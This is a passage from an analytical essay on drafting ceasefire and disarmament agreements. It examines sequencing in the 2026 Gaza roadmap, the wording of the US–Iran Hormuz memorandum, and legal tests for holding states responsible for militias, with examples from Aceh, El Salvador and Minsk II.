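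The rest of the bargain, Hamas's weapons for Israel's withdrawal, had no comparable steps. Under paragraph 7 of the resolution, Israeli forces withdraw according to "standards, milestones, and timeframes linked to demilitarization". The Israeli military, the guarantor states, the United States and a new International Stabilization Force are to agree on these, and Hamas has no part in setting them. The word "linked" also doesn't specify the order of demilitarization and withdrawal. The plan has regional states guarantee Hamas's compliance but includes no similar guarantee of Israel's.

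*Hollow Promises* (International Crisis Group, 2026) describes the months of bargaining that followed. In March Nickolay Mladenov, the Board of Peace's envoy, proposed that the factions surrender all their weapons over 250 days, without explicitly linking this to Israeli withdrawals. The factions wanted Israel to complete the first phase before they began disarming, and then to withdraw in step with their disarmament. In May the Board reported to the Security Council that Hamas was "the principal obstacle" (Blackburn, 2026).

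On 30 July the Board announced that Hamas and other factions had accepted a 15-point roadmap. Five clauses in the text printed by The Jerusalem Post govern the order of steps.

| Clause | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both sides complete their ceasefire commitments. A timetable follows within 14 days after all parties approve the roadmap. | What happens if a party never approves |
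| 3 | Each phase waits for "verified completion" of the one before. | Whether disarmament and withdrawal are parts of one phase or two successive ones |
| 8 | Heavy weapons, workshops, depots and tunnels go in a "gradual, sequential and time-bound manner", "linked to an Israeli withdrawal, in phases". | How many phases, how many weapons, and how far the troops move in each |
| 10 | Gaza's militias give up their weapons too. | Which groups are militias |
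| 13 | Israel completes a phased withdrawal on an "agreed upon timetable", consistent with clause 8 and Trump's plan. | Who must agree the timetable |

Under Clause 8, disarmament starts only after both sides have met the remaining ceasefire commitments, the stabilisation force has deployed, and the National Committee for the Administration of Gaza, a body of Palestinian technocrats, has entered the territory. All three steps require Israel's cooperation, so Israel can delay them and then cite Hamas's weapons as its reason for staying. A commercial tribunal might apply the rule that a party cannot rely on the failure of a condition it has blocked in bad faith. But Israel could answer that it never accepted the roadmap, and that the October plan, which it did accept, sets no date for the committee's entry.

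An International Verification Committee is to certify each phase. The Board sets it up, with members from the guarantor states, the stabilisation force and the Board itself. The committee can extend the timetable and observe violations. Unlike the head of the Aceh mission, it has no stated power to make rulings that bind both sides, and the roadmap has no voting rule for when the committee's members disagree.

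### From "lockstep" to disarmament first

From the start, the Board described the sequence of disarmament and withdrawal in two different ways. In its commentary on the roadmap, reproduced by the Center for Israel Education (2026), it called progress "performance-based, not time-based" and the process "step-for-step". In its announcement, however, it described Hamas relinquishing all its weapons, "which will be followed by Israeli withdrawal". On 31 July Mladenov wrote that withdrawal "must move in lockstep with decommissioning", according to NPR's *Trump announces deal for Hamas to disarm*. A senior Hamas official told NPR that Israel first had to honour the ceasefire's opening phase, "including withdrawal".

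The plan for Israel to withdraw as Hamas disarmed lasted three days. On 3 August, after its delegation met Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, the Board declared that Israel would withdraw beyond the Yellow Line only after Hamas had given up its light weapons, heavy weapons and tunnels. The Media Line's *Board of Peace Backs Hamas Disarmament-First Gaza Framework* reports the Board's claim that Hamas had committed to this order in talks with the mediators. That seems unlikely, because according to *Hollow Promises*, other mediators had understood that withdrawal and disarmament would happen together, and so had the Israeli politicians who denounced the roadmap for that reason.

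The document adopted Israel's order, but Netanyahu rejected it on 9 August, saying the army would not withdraw at all until Hamas was disarmed (Khalil and Sio, 2026, *Israeli prime minister rejects Trump's 15-point plan for Gaza*). The 14 days for writing a timetable run from approval by all parties, so they had not begun. On 17 August Jared Kushner, the US envoy, gave Hamas 60 to 90 days to start surrendering weapons and tunnels, after which Washington would back Israel to "finish the job". The 90 days ended in mid-November without a handover or the threatened full-scale offensive.

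Mladenov used another formula before the Security Council on 26 August: "Withdrawal follows verified decommissioning and proceeds in phases" (quoted in JNS's *Inside the growing rift between Israel and Trump's Board of Peace*). This could mean that all the weapons go first, or that each batch of weapons releases a further withdrawal. The second reading fits clause 8 better, since a withdrawal that begins only after disarmament ends can hardly be linked to a gradual process. The resolution is more favourable to Israel, because it makes demilitarisation the standard for withdrawal and lets Israeli troops keep a security perimeter until Gaza is safe from any renewed threat.

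### The case for each order

Israel's argument starts with the attack of October 2023, in which Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people. Hamas has not renounced the aim behind it. The Times of Israel's *Board of Peace hails Gaza 'turning point'* reports that the Hamas leader Khalil al-Hayya reaffirmed a pledge to continue "the project of jihad" on 30 November 2026, and argues that Hamas has the patience to outlast any long process it signs. Nobody else is likely to disarm Hamas by force. Kobi Michael, an Israeli security researcher, told JNS that he sees no troop-contributing country willing to fight it. He also objects that the weapons would stay in Gaza, held by a Palestinian committee that Hamas could intimidate. On this view, the Israeli army's presence is the only pressure Hamas can't wait out, so Israel would be foolish to trade it for promises.

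Hamas can point out that it has already returned the hostages, a step it cannot reverse. Israel has only partly met its first-phase commitments, as Mladenov acknowledged to the Security Council in Arab News' *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to*. Gaza's Health Ministry counts more than 1,700 Palestinians killed in Israeli attacks since the ceasefire, and Israeli troops now hold about two-thirds of the territory, according to The Straits Times' *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says*. If Hamas disarmed first, no one could make Israel leave afterwards. In a September statement carried by Xinhua's *Hamas says ready to implement roadmap agreed with "Board of Peace"* (2026), a Hamas spokesman blamed the deadlock partly on the Board's inability to compel Israel. Hamas officials told Crisis Group that they also need small arms against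 criminal gangs, some of which operate with Israeli support.

Neither argument justifies the order that its side demands. Israel's fears are strongest about the last stages, when its troops would be back at the perimeter and sending them in again would do it serious diplomatic harm. Those fears are a reason to keep the early withdrawals small and make the late ones conditional on thorough checks, but a weak reason to refuse a first pullback of a kilometre or two, which its army could reverse in a day. Hamas's experience supports asking Israel to take the first step and end its strikes, but it does not require keeping every rocket until Israel has met all its commitments. Regional mediators had proposed a compromise in which heavy weapons would go into monitored storage and talks on rifles would follow. Netanyahu ruled this out, calling the AK-47 the heavy weapon that did the most damage on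 7 October.

### Gaza in November and December 2026

In its second report, in mid-November, the Board faulted both sides. Israel was continuing its strikes and holding up the Palestinian police, the technocratic committee, the stabilisation force and winter shelter, according to The National, which saw the report. Hamas was still attacking Israeli forces and taxing goods. The Board complained that every day of Israeli strikes delayed the test of Hamas's promise to disarm. As the report emerged, Israel began one of its largest ground operations since the ceasefire.

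When Mladenov presented the findings to the Security Council on 30 November, he said, "Neither party may treat the other's delay as license for its own inaction." This rule is sound for the ceasefire's first-phase duties, such as letting in aid, because those duties do not depend on Hamas's disarmament. But it would defeat the purpose of the roadmap's staged exchange, in which each side's steps depend on the other's. The Board would have needed to specify which duties were conditional and which were not.

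By then, pressure from Washington had led Israel to take one step. On 29 November the cabinet approved a pilot deployment of the stabilisation force, and Israel signed an agreement on the troops' legal status. Ministers had made a similar decision about four months earlier, but Netanyahu retracted it, as Magid notes in *Board of Peace says it exerted 'massive' pressure on Israel*. The force's American commander, Major General Jasper Jeffers, expects up to 500 personnel to enter Israeli-controlled Rafah within 60 days.

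The parties disagree about what the force's troops will do in Gaza. Israel's Foreign Ministry says the force has "one defined mission", disarming Hamas, according to JNS's *ISF chief says ready to receive up to 500 troops*. When asked when Hamas would start handing over weapons, Jeffers replied, "First things first." Hamas expects the troops to separate Israeli soldiers from Palestinians. Mladenov wants them to help the technocratic committee and its police collect the weapons, and opposes placing them along the Yellow Line now because that could divide Gaza permanently. Egypt's foreign ministry said it wants the deployment to coincide with an Israeli withdrawal, according to Arab News' *Hamas announces its readiness to cooperate with peacekeeping forces in Gaza*. Clause 8 makes "deployment" of the force a condition of disarmament but doesn't specify how many troops must deploy or where.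 Israel could soon argue that 500 soldiers in Rafah satisfy the condition, while Hamas could argue that 500 is too few when the planned force is 20,000.

On 5 December Hamas repeated that it was ready to cooperate with the force. The same day Mladenov said that disarmament had not begun and that the technocratic committee had still not taken over public services, according to Jewish Insider's *Board of Peace official* (2026). He gave no date for the committee's entry. Israel was also refusing to let several thousand police recruits it had vetted leave for training in Egypt. Mladenov warned that if the deadlock continued, the Board and his office would "have to pack up and leave".

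### Why two exchanges finished

In Aceh and El Salvador, both parties had signed the same text, which divided disarmament into specified fractions with dates. A third party was present from the first stage and could keep a dispute from ending the exchange. In Aceh it could rule on the dispute, and in El Salvador it could negotiate a new calendar. North Korea's agreements had detailed steps for a time, but no one had the authority to settle the disputes over enrichment and sampling. Gaza's roadmap names a certifier but has no timetable, and one principal party rejects it. After disarming, GAM and the FMLN could compete for power in elections, while Trump's plan bars Hamas from any role in governing Gaza.

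One objection is that the conflicts in Aceh and El Salvador were easier to end. GAM had suffered heavy losses under martial law, and the tsunami of December 2004, which killed well over 100,000 people in Aceh, made both sides want peace and foreign aid. In El Salvador, a rebel offensive in 1989 had shown that neither army could win, and both sides were losing foreign support as the Cold War ended. Neither insurgency threatened to destroy the state it fought. North Korea, by contrast, was bargaining over a nuclear programme that its leaders may regard as their only reliable protection against a superpower, and Israel and Hamas each suspect the other of wanting its destruction. On this view, well-designed verification is a sign that the parties were already willing to comply, because parties who intend to comply have little reason to resist a strong certifier.

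In December 2002, the Indonesian government and GAM signed an earlier agreement on Aceh, under which GAM would put its weapons into storage and the army would move to defensive positions. A joint committee with foreign members monitored the agreement but could not impose a solution when each side accused the other of failing to act. The deal collapsed within six months, and the government launched a major offensive in May 2003. The 2005 agreement had clearer numbers and a stronger monitor, which suggests that better design helped. But by then GAM had also dropped its demand for independence and the tsunami had struck, so politics may explain the difference just as well.

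El Salvador is better evidence that design matters, because the exchange stalled repeatedly within a single year and resumed after the UN had negotiated new dates. The parties' basic interests are unlikely to have changed each time. Evidently, willing parties can get stuck, and a trusted outsider can help them resume. The case is weaker evidence that the same outsider could persuade an unwilling party, because the UN was adjusting a calendar that both sides had accepted, whereas Israel has yet to accept one in Gaza.

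## Wording a condition so that both sides read it the same way

Unlike the Gaza roadmap, the Islamabad Memorandum of June 2026 had the signatures of both main parties, but it still collapsed within a month. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran had responded by almost completely closing the Strait of Hormuz, which before the war carried about a fifth of global oil and liquefied natural gas. The US Navy was blockading Iranian ports. On 17 June, after mediation led by Pakistan, President Donald Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian of Iran signed a 14-point text that declared the war over, reopened the strait and allowed 60 days to negotiate a final deal. Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) reproduces the text in full.

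### Six articles, read twice

Article 4 comes closest to a staged exchange. The United States was to start lifting its blockade at once and end it within 30 days. Meanwhile, ship traffic would be "in proportion to the numbers of pre-war traffic being restored by" Iran. Presumably, the more ships Iran let through the strait, the more the United States would let into Iranian ports. If Iran restored 40 per cent of the traffic by day 30, Washington could cite the proportion to keep most of the blockade, while Tehran could cite the deadline to demand its end. American forces also had to leave the "proximity" of Iran within 30 days of a final deal. Chatham House's *The US–Iran memorandum of understanding nods to international law* (2026) points out that "proximity" may or may not include US bases in the Gulf.

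Under article 5, Iran would "make arrangements using its best efforts" for the safe passage of commercial ships, free of charge "for 60 days only". The Revolutionary Guards, the force that patrols the strait for Iran, took "arrangements" to include choosing the ships' routes, according to Gulf News' *Clause 5*. Washington read the article as a duty to let ships pass. The 60-day limit caused a similar disagreement, because Tehran could infer a right to charge afterwards. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds that the wording arguably allows this, although a toll would violate international law. Libman (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran MOU and the Future of Maritime Shipping*, adds that it is unclear whether the 60 days began at signing or once the strait was clear of mines.

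Article 10 promised immediate waivers for Iranian oil exports, to last until sanctions ended. The text Iran signed does not make them conditional on the country's behaviour. Yet a senior US official, quoted by The Express Tribune (2026), described the deal as "a dial" that would increase economic relief as Iran's behaviour improved.

Article 11 promised to make Iran's frozen funds "fully available for use", payable to anyone its central bank chose, under procedures the two sides would agree on during the talks. On 22 June Vice President JD Vance said the United States and Qatar would control the money and that it could buy American corn, soy and wheat. Iran's ambassador in Geneva replied that Iran alone would decide, according to Geo News' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026). The text supports Iran on who picks the recipients. But without agreed procedures no payment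 fell due, and on 30 June Qatar said it had not transferred the $6 billion it held.

Article 12 provided for an "executive mechanism" to monitor all this, without giving details. Article 13 made talks on the final deal depend on the "continuing implementation" of articles 1, 4, 5, 10 and 11, so either side could halt the talks by alleging that the other had stopped performing. It also limited the talks "exclusively" to the remaining articles. Article 5 covered the strait, so the only negotiation the memorandum created could not settle what that article meant.

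| Article | What a judge of compliance would have needed |
|---|---|
| 4 (blockade) | A pre-war figure, a unit (ships or tonnage), a source for the count, and a rule for day 30 if traffic was still low |
| 5 (strait) | The permitted routes, the day the 60 days began, and a test of "best efforts" |
| 10 (oil) | The grounds on which Washington could suspend the waivers |
| 11 (funds) | A payment date, and a default procedure if talks about procedures stalled |
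| 12 (monitoring) | Members, a starting date and powers |
| 13 (talks) | Someone to decide whether implementation was "continuing" |

### From the first ship to the new blockade

The US Treasury issued the oil licence on 22 June. On 25 June the Revolutionary Guards warned that only ships on Iranian routes would have safe passage, and hours later Iran attacked the *Ever Lovely*, a Singapore-flagged cargo ship, in Omani waters. The United States bombed missile and drone stores and coastal radars the next day. Then an Iranian drone attacked a second ship, Iran targeted US bases in Bahrain and Kuwait, and the Americans struck again. On 28 June Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the memorandum made Iran solely responsible for managing the strait.

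After a lull, Iran fired on more ships. On 7 July the United States revoked the oil licence and began a new series of strikes. Trump declared the ceasefire "over" the following day, and on the second night US forces hit 90 targets, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). On 12 July the Guards announced that the strait was closed, but the US Navy said a southern route remained open. On 13 July Trump reinstated the blockade, effective the next day. He also proposed a 20 per cent fee on cargo passing through the strait, although his government had said the strait would stay toll-free.

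Iranian Foreign Ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei said that the memorandum rested on "commitment for commitment" and that Iran therefore owed nothing while Washington broke its promises, according to Gulf News. The phrase, which also appears in the 2005 statement on North Korea, ties the two sides' duties together without specifying which duty depends on which, so one side could use a late payment as an excuse for closing a strait.

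Each government accuses the other of breaking the deal first. Washington says the attacks on merchant ships came first, and that the strikes and the lost licence were responses. Tehran says Washington had continuously violated its obligations, according to Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026). Iranian officials also cited Israeli attacks in Lebanon, where article 1 had promised peace on Israel's behalf even though Israel never signed.

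The American case is stronger on shipping. Even if Iran could set routes in its own waters, attacking a ship in Oman's waters is hardly a best effort at safe passage. Iran's best textual point is the revoked licence, since article 10 contained no condition, but the revocation came twelve days after the attack on the *Ever Lovely*. Iran's complaint about the money is weaker because there was no payment date.

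Article 1, however, forbids the two states to use or threaten force against each other, and the *Ever Lovely* belonged to neither. By Libman's dates, the United States was the first signatory to strike the other after the signing, on 26 June, and Chatham House notes that Trump threatened to attack Iran again as he signed. A judge could therefore blame Iran by starting from article 5, or the United States by starting from article 1. The memorandum has no rule on whether a breach of one article excuses a breach of another.

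### What "best efforts" requires

An obligation of result is a duty to bring something about, while an obligation of conduct is only a duty to try. Republic World's *The Paper That Reopens the Sea* contrasts a firm obligation that Iran "shall reopen the strait within thirty days" with a promise of best endeavours. If the strait is still closed on day 31, that is enough to show a breach of the firm obligation, but somebody would have to judge how hard Iran tried to show a breach of the softer one. The test in UNIDROIT's principles for commercial contracts is what a reasonable person of the same kind would have done in the same circumstances, which is not easy to apply to a navy.

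A draft leaked just before publication was firmer than the signed article 5. According to the summary in Xinhua's *Key takeaways from 14-point draft U.S.-Iran memorandum seen by media* (2026), Iran would take steps to ensure that shipping returned to its pre-war volume within 30 days. The signed article dropped the volume and added "best efforts". It also provides that traffic "will be instated within 30 days", which looks like an obligation of result, but it doesn't specify how much traffic or who is responsible for restoring it.

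There was a good reason to soften the promise. Iran can clear mines, but it cannot make a shipowner sail or an insurer cut its premiums. Hilotin, in *Half open, half closed*, reported in late June that security doubts and the cost of war-risk insurance were keeping tankers away. A promise of pre-war traffic would have put Iran in breach because of other people's caution. But whether Iran fires on ships or charges them is entirely up to Iran, and for those acts "best efforts" is far too weak. A better article 5 would match each duty to the control that Iran has:

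> Iran shall not attack any merchant ship, lay mines or charge for passage. Iran shall clear mines from both lanes on the annexed chart by day 30. Iran shall use its best efforts to bring shipping back, and shall at least publish a daily report on mine clearance.

The daily report gives the certifier one definite thing to check under the vaguest of the three duties.

### Relief now, nuclear limits later

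Critics objected more to the order of the steps than to the wording. The oil waivers and the first easing of the blockade were due on signing. Article 8 left Iran's enriched uranium to a mechanism that the parties would agree on later, with dilution inside Iran under IAEA supervision as the minimum. Article 9 froze the nuclear programme as it stood. Joe Funderburke, a former US National Security Council official, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Trust, Then Verify Later* (2026) that this reversed the order of the 2015 nuclear deal, in which inspectors verified Iran's limits before relief began.

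His more serious point concerns the inspectors. They had stopped work in Iran after 28 February and could not confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which might be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. They could not verify a freeze on this material without finding it. The administration answered partly with understandings outside the text. According to International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*, Vance mentioned "gentlemen's agreements", some of them oral, and the envoy Steve Witkoff reportedly described a side letter inviting the IAEA to inspect. The parties may remember oral terms differently, so a drafter should either write them down or add a clause stating that the document contains the whole agreement.

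Even Funderburke concedes that a "circuit breaker" was the right call in June, after the United States and Iran had traded strikes and Israel and Iran had fought their heaviest exchange in months. The order of the memorandum's steps is also easier to defend than he allows, because Washington went first with steps it could mostly reverse. It cancelled the oil licence after fifteen days and restored the blockade within a month. The frozen money, which would have been hard to recover, was still in Qatar at the end of June.

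The fear that relief would become permanent before Iran accepted any limits proved largely unfounded. But the halt to the fighting was worth less than its supporters had hoped. The attack on the *Ever Lovely* came just eight days after the signing, and the 60 days for talks ran out in August without a nuclear agreement.

### Article 4 as a formula

The idea in article 4, less blockade for more shipping, is a good one that can be written as arithmetic. Let $\bar{T}$ be the average number of merchant ships passing through the strait per day over the previous seven days, and $B$ a fixed pre-war figure. The share of the blockade that the United States lifts is

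$$L = \min\left(1, \frac{\bar{T}}{B}\right)$$

Let $L$ be the fraction of the usual traffic to and from Iranian ports that the US Navy must let through, so that a share of the blockade refers to actual ship traffic. Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) cites the commander of the Guards' navy, who put pre-war traffic at more than 3,600 vessels a month, or about 120 a day. Suppose that 20 of those 120 used Iranian ports. The formula has to exclude them because the United States decides how many of them sail, so $B$ is 100.

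| Day | Other ships per day (seven-day average) | Share lifted | Ships allowed to use Iranian ports per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5% | 1 |
| 10 | 30 | 30% | 6 |
| 20, after a steady week | 70 | 70% | 14 |
| 21, after one day with no traffic | 60 | 60% | 12 |
| 27, after seven days with no traffic | 0 | 0% | 0 |

If an attack empties the strait for a day, Iran loses two ships a day instead of its entire oil licence, without anyone first having to prove who fired. If Iran closes the strait for a week, the full blockade returns automatically. The averaging prevents a storm or one frightened captain from ending the deal.

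The two sides would next dispute the ship count. In early December the Guards' commander said that traffic had fallen to five or six ships a day. Standart's *Иранът каза кога ще отвори Ормузкия проток* cited monitoring figures that showed traffic only about 65 per cent below the pre-war level in the week to 18 November. The two figures are more than two weeks apart, but under the formula the first would let about one ship a day into Iranian ports and the second seven. The commander was boasting of how few ships got through, but the formula would give him every reason to claim a higher number. The text therefore has to name one data source and a substitute in case that source stops publishing.

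Iran could also inflate the count by sending small coasters back and forth. Setting a minimum size would help, as would counting each ship at most once a week. Counting tonnage would be better, since a supertanker matters more than a coaster, although one cancelled voyage could then change the average a lot. The United States could lower the count by advising ships to wait or by delaying its escorts, and so keep its blockade while appearing to comply. To guard against this, the parties could let the share rise by two percentage points for every day without an attack or a new mine, regardless of traffic, but they might then dispute again who laid a mine.

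Ships that cross under American escort, against Iran's wishes, are also hard to classify. The words "restored by" Iran in article 4 suggest excluding them, but then the parties would have to argue over every voyage. Counting them is simpler, but it rewards Iran for ships it tried to stop, so the separate ban on attacks needs its own penalty. Finally, Iran might prefer to stay at 50 per cent indefinitely, because it would have half its trade back while keeping half its leverage. A date by which both sides must either finish or renegotiate would make that less attractive.

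### When vagueness helps

The negotiators probably knew that article 5 was unclear. Analysts interviewed for Anadolu's *Why Article 5 is the Iran-US deal's biggest sticking point* say that political questions were deliberately left open to secure the wider deal. That can be a sensible choice. Talks had been stalled for two months, and a precise sentence about who runs the strait would have forced one government to back down in public. Vague wording let both presidents sign and claim success at home. It might also have allowed trade to resume and the question to become less important over time.

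Leaving a phrase vague works when nobody has to act on it for a while. Article 8 left open whether Iran could enrich uranium in future, and the clashes of June and July were about other things. But the wording on Hormuz mattered as soon as the first ship left the Gulf, because its captain had to take either the Iranian route or the southern one, and either choice contradicted one government's reading. Before leaving a phrase vague, a drafter should ask whether both sides could act on their own readings on the first day without conflict. The Hormuz wording fails this test, so Libman is right to call its ambiguity "destructive".

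Leonardo Mazzucco, a Gulf security researcher quoted by Anadolu, doubts that the wording was the core problem. He thinks Iran believed the United States had accepted Iranian primacy in the strait, while Washington believed it had agreed to a temporary measure. Clearer wording would not have changed what either side wanted, but it could have separated the question of who governs the strait from that of which routes ships use in the near term. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 makes a similar separation. It leaves old territorial claims unresolved, provides that nothing done under the treaty strengthens or weakens them, and sets definite rules for using the continent. Article 5 could have let ships use either route for 60 days, with neither choice counting as evidence of anyone's rights. If Iran had refused those terms, Washington would have found out before it eased the blockade.

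### The drafts of October and November

Later proposals included some of what the memorandum lacked. In September Iran offered to reopen the strait within seven days of an agreement. Its plan required Washington to lift the blockade, unfreeze assets and approve an Iranian-backed route, according to Khaleej Times' *Qatar dismisses 'misleading' claims US, Iran failed to reach deal* (2026). Trump rejected it. In late October Qatar presented a different seven-day draft, with daily steps for each side and several countries as guarantors, according to Mills and Adballah's *Qatari mediators present Iran with new deal to end the war* (2026).

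Press accounts of the drafts then became more detailed, though no text appeared. NDTV Profit, relaying the broadcaster Al Arabiya, described a framework that tied each concession to an independently verified step by the other side and sent disputes to mediators and guarantors, possibly including China. In early November, UA.News' *US approves draft memorandum by Qatari mediators* relayed a report that Washington had approved the Qatari draft, under which Iran would announce a nuclear concession at the same time as the United States announced a partial release of frozen assets. Simultaneous announcements spare both governments the embarrassment of conceding first, but they do not settle who performs first, because a shipment of uranium is much harder to synchronise than an announcement.

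Neither side signed. Al-Monitor's *Trump meets Qatar PM as mediators push Iran deal* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Iran's demands "outrageous and ridiculous". Iran kept promoting a two-day version of its own plan. In Albeu's *Iran offers to reopen the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours*, an Iranian researcher says Washington's first-day obligations would include withdrawing its forces from the region, lifting its sanctions and paying compensation for the war. Iran would reopen the strait on the second day, under its own rules. No government could do all of that in a day, so the shorter timetable mostly restores the demand that the United States go first. On 6 December, Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Submitted a Plan to the US to End Hostilities* reported that Washington had not officially responded and that there was no new ceasefire.

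## Naming who is bound, and who answers for armed groups and allies

The US–Iran memorandum promised peace in Lebanon, but neither Israel nor Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Shiite armed movement it fights there, signed it. Promises like this are common because one side often refuses to meet the people who are shooting at it. A government or foreign patron signs instead, and when the shooting resumes, it says that it does not command the men who fired. That may be true, but a signatory that had secretly ordered the attack would say the same. An agreement therefore needs a rule on when a party is responsible for what others do.

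### Two courts and two tests of control

If the agreement does not specify who answers for an armed group, general international law applies. A state answers for a group that acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. International courts disagree about how much control this takes.

The stricter test comes from a case about the contras, rebels who fought Nicaragua's left-wing government in the 1980s. The International Court of Justice (1986) found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra force. A former contra leader testified that the CIA paid its directors' salaries and supplied everything from mortars to boots. But the Court did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' killings and kidnappings, because Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the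 operations in which these crimes took place. The Court did hold the United States responsible for its own acts, such as arming the rebels and giving them a manual that recommended "neutralizing" local judges.

A looser test came from the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes committed in 1992. Some of the charges applied only if the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro. In 1999 the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) asked whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of that army. A state has overall control of an organised armed group if it finances and equips the group and helps coordinate or plan its general military activity, even without proof that it ordered the particular crime. The judges reasoned, in a passage collected in IRMCT's *Internal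 armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, that members of an organised group normally obey its head, so control over the group as a whole is enough. For a crowd or a lone gunman, they still required specific instructions or public approval afterwards.

The judges found that Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army. Eight years later, the International Court of Justice (2007) considered the Srebrenica massacre of July 1995, in which that army killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men. It held that the overall control test stretched a state's responsibility "almost to breaking point". Bosnia had to show that Yugoslavia had given instructions for each operation or had effective control of it, and could not. The two rulings do not flatly contradict each other, since they concern different years, and the Court accepted that the looser test might suit the question of whether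 a war is international. But it refused to use that test to decide what a state is responsible for.

The strict test protects a state from blame for crimes it could not have stopped. It also makes it harder for the victim of a militia to justify bombing the militia's patron. But it lets a patron pay for everything and escape responsibility by never giving an order. A drafter does not have to accept either test, because the Court left room for a "clearly expressed" special rule.

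### One militia under both tests

Suppose a militia called the River Guard operates near A's positions. B pays its wages and supplies its mortars, and three of B's officers attend the monthly meeting where the militia's commanders plan their campaign. A militia mortar crew kills two of A's soldiers. A has bank records of the wages and minutes of the meetings, but no evidence that B ordered the attack.

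| What A can prove | Does B answer under effective control? | Under overall control? |
|---|---|---|
| B pays and arms the River Guard but takes no part in its planning | No | No |
| B's officers also help to plan its campaign | No | Yes |
| One of B's officers directed that night's attack | Yes | Yes |

The two tests give opposite answers in the second row, which is the case that A can prove. Both tests also encourage evasion. The effective control test gives B a reason to avoid knowing about individual attacks, and the overall control test gives it a reason to stop attending the meetings. If B stopped attending, it would lose some of its influence over the militia, and A might be left with a less restrained enemy.

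B can also become responsible after the event. When Iranian students stormed the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not treat the seizure as Iran's act, but it held that the students became agents of the state once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it. Similarly, B would be responsible for the mortar crew's next attack if its president told them to keep firing, but not if he merely praised them.

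### Responsibility without control

A duty of due diligence is an obligation of conduct that requires a party to do what it reasonably can to prevent harm by others, whether or not it controls them. The Srebrenica judgment did not attribute the massacre to Serbia, but it found that Serbia had breached such a duty under the Genocide Convention.

On 14 July 1995, while the killings were under way, the Yugoslav leader Slobodan Milošević met the European negotiator Carl Bildt at a hunting lodge near Belgrade. Milošević agreed to several humanitarian demands but claimed that he had no control over the matter. A few hours later General Ratko Mladić, the commander of the Bosnian Serb army, arrived, and with Milošević's help the negotiators reached an agreement in principle. The International Court of Justice later found that Belgrade's claim to be powerless hardly matched its known influence. According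 to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), Bosnia did not have to prove that Belgrade could have stopped the genocide, only that it had means to try and manifestly did not use them.

On this approach, A could win its case over the mortar attack by showing that B knew an attack was likely and never threatened to stop the wages. But the agreement has to create the duty B is accused of breaching. States have a general duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm another state, as the Court held in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, but a patron whose militia operates abroad has no equally general duty to make it respect a ceasefire. The agreement should also set the penalty for a breach. Bosnia received no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre, because the Court could not establish that more effort from Belgrade would have prevented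 it.

### Five ways to write the clause

A drafter who knows that the River Guard exists can deal with it in several ways, which differ mainly in what A would have to prove after an attack.

| Clause | What A must prove | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The River Guard signs | Its men fired | A has to recognise it, and it can demand concessions of its own |
| B guarantees the River Guard's conduct | Its men fired | B may be in breach over men it cannot stop |
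| B must "use its influence" | B had means to restrain it and did not use them | A long argument about how hard B tried |
| An annex names the units for which B answers | A listed unit fired | Renamed or breakaway units escape |
| Attacks from territory B holds count as B's unless B shows otherwise | Where the fire came from | An outsider can frame B |

A group's own signature is the best solution when its leaders can control its fighters, as the Free Aceh Movement's leaders mostly could. A guarantee is risky because if B loses a large deposit whenever the River Guard fires, the militia's commander can blackmail B. The Northern Ireland agreement of 1998 relied on the parties' influence, which was easier for them to accept than a guarantee. An annex is easy to apply, provided it also covers successor units and any unit that later joins the group.

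The last option shifts the burden of proof, as the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal did in *Yeager v. Iran* (1987). After the Iranian revolution of 1979, armed guards forced Americans to leave the country, and the victims claimed compensation. The tribunal presumed that the guards were acting for the new government. Iran then had to show that they were not, or that it could not control them, and general appeals for better discipline did not count. The presumption makes sense when B controls the territory, because B has the patrol logs and can reach the launch site, but it would be unfair to a patron several countries away.

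B could also combine these choices by guaranteeing its own army and the listed units, accepting the presumption for its territory, and promising to use its influence over everyone else. A patron can also avoid disputes over who commands whom by promising something it fully controls, such as stopping the wages for thirty days after any attack.

### Minsk II and the party that was not a party

The second Minsk agreement of 12 February 2015 was meant to end the war in eastern Ukraine between the government and separatists whom Russia armed and supported with its own troops. The signatories were former Ukrainian president Leonid Kuchma, Russia's ambassador to Ukraine, a representative of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and the two separatist leaders, who signed without titles. Point 10 called for "withdrawal of all foreign armed formations" from Ukraine, but did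 not specify whose formations these were or who had to withdraw them.

Russia maintained that it was a mediator, like France and Germany, and therefore had no obligations under the agreement. It denied having troops in the region. Ukraine regarded Russia as the enemy and held that the Russian ambassador's signature made Russia a party. In 2023, after the agreement had collapsed, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had had effective control of the separatist areas since May 2014, nine months before the signing.

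Naming Russia as a bound party in Minsk II would not have settled the order of the steps. Under point 9, Ukraine would recover control of its border with Russia "starting on day 1 after the local elections" in the separatist areas. The handover would end only after a "comprehensive political settlement", which included constitutional reform. Point 11 required a new constitution by the end of 2015, with decentralisation as "a key element". The details for the separatist areas had to be agreed with the separatists' representatives.

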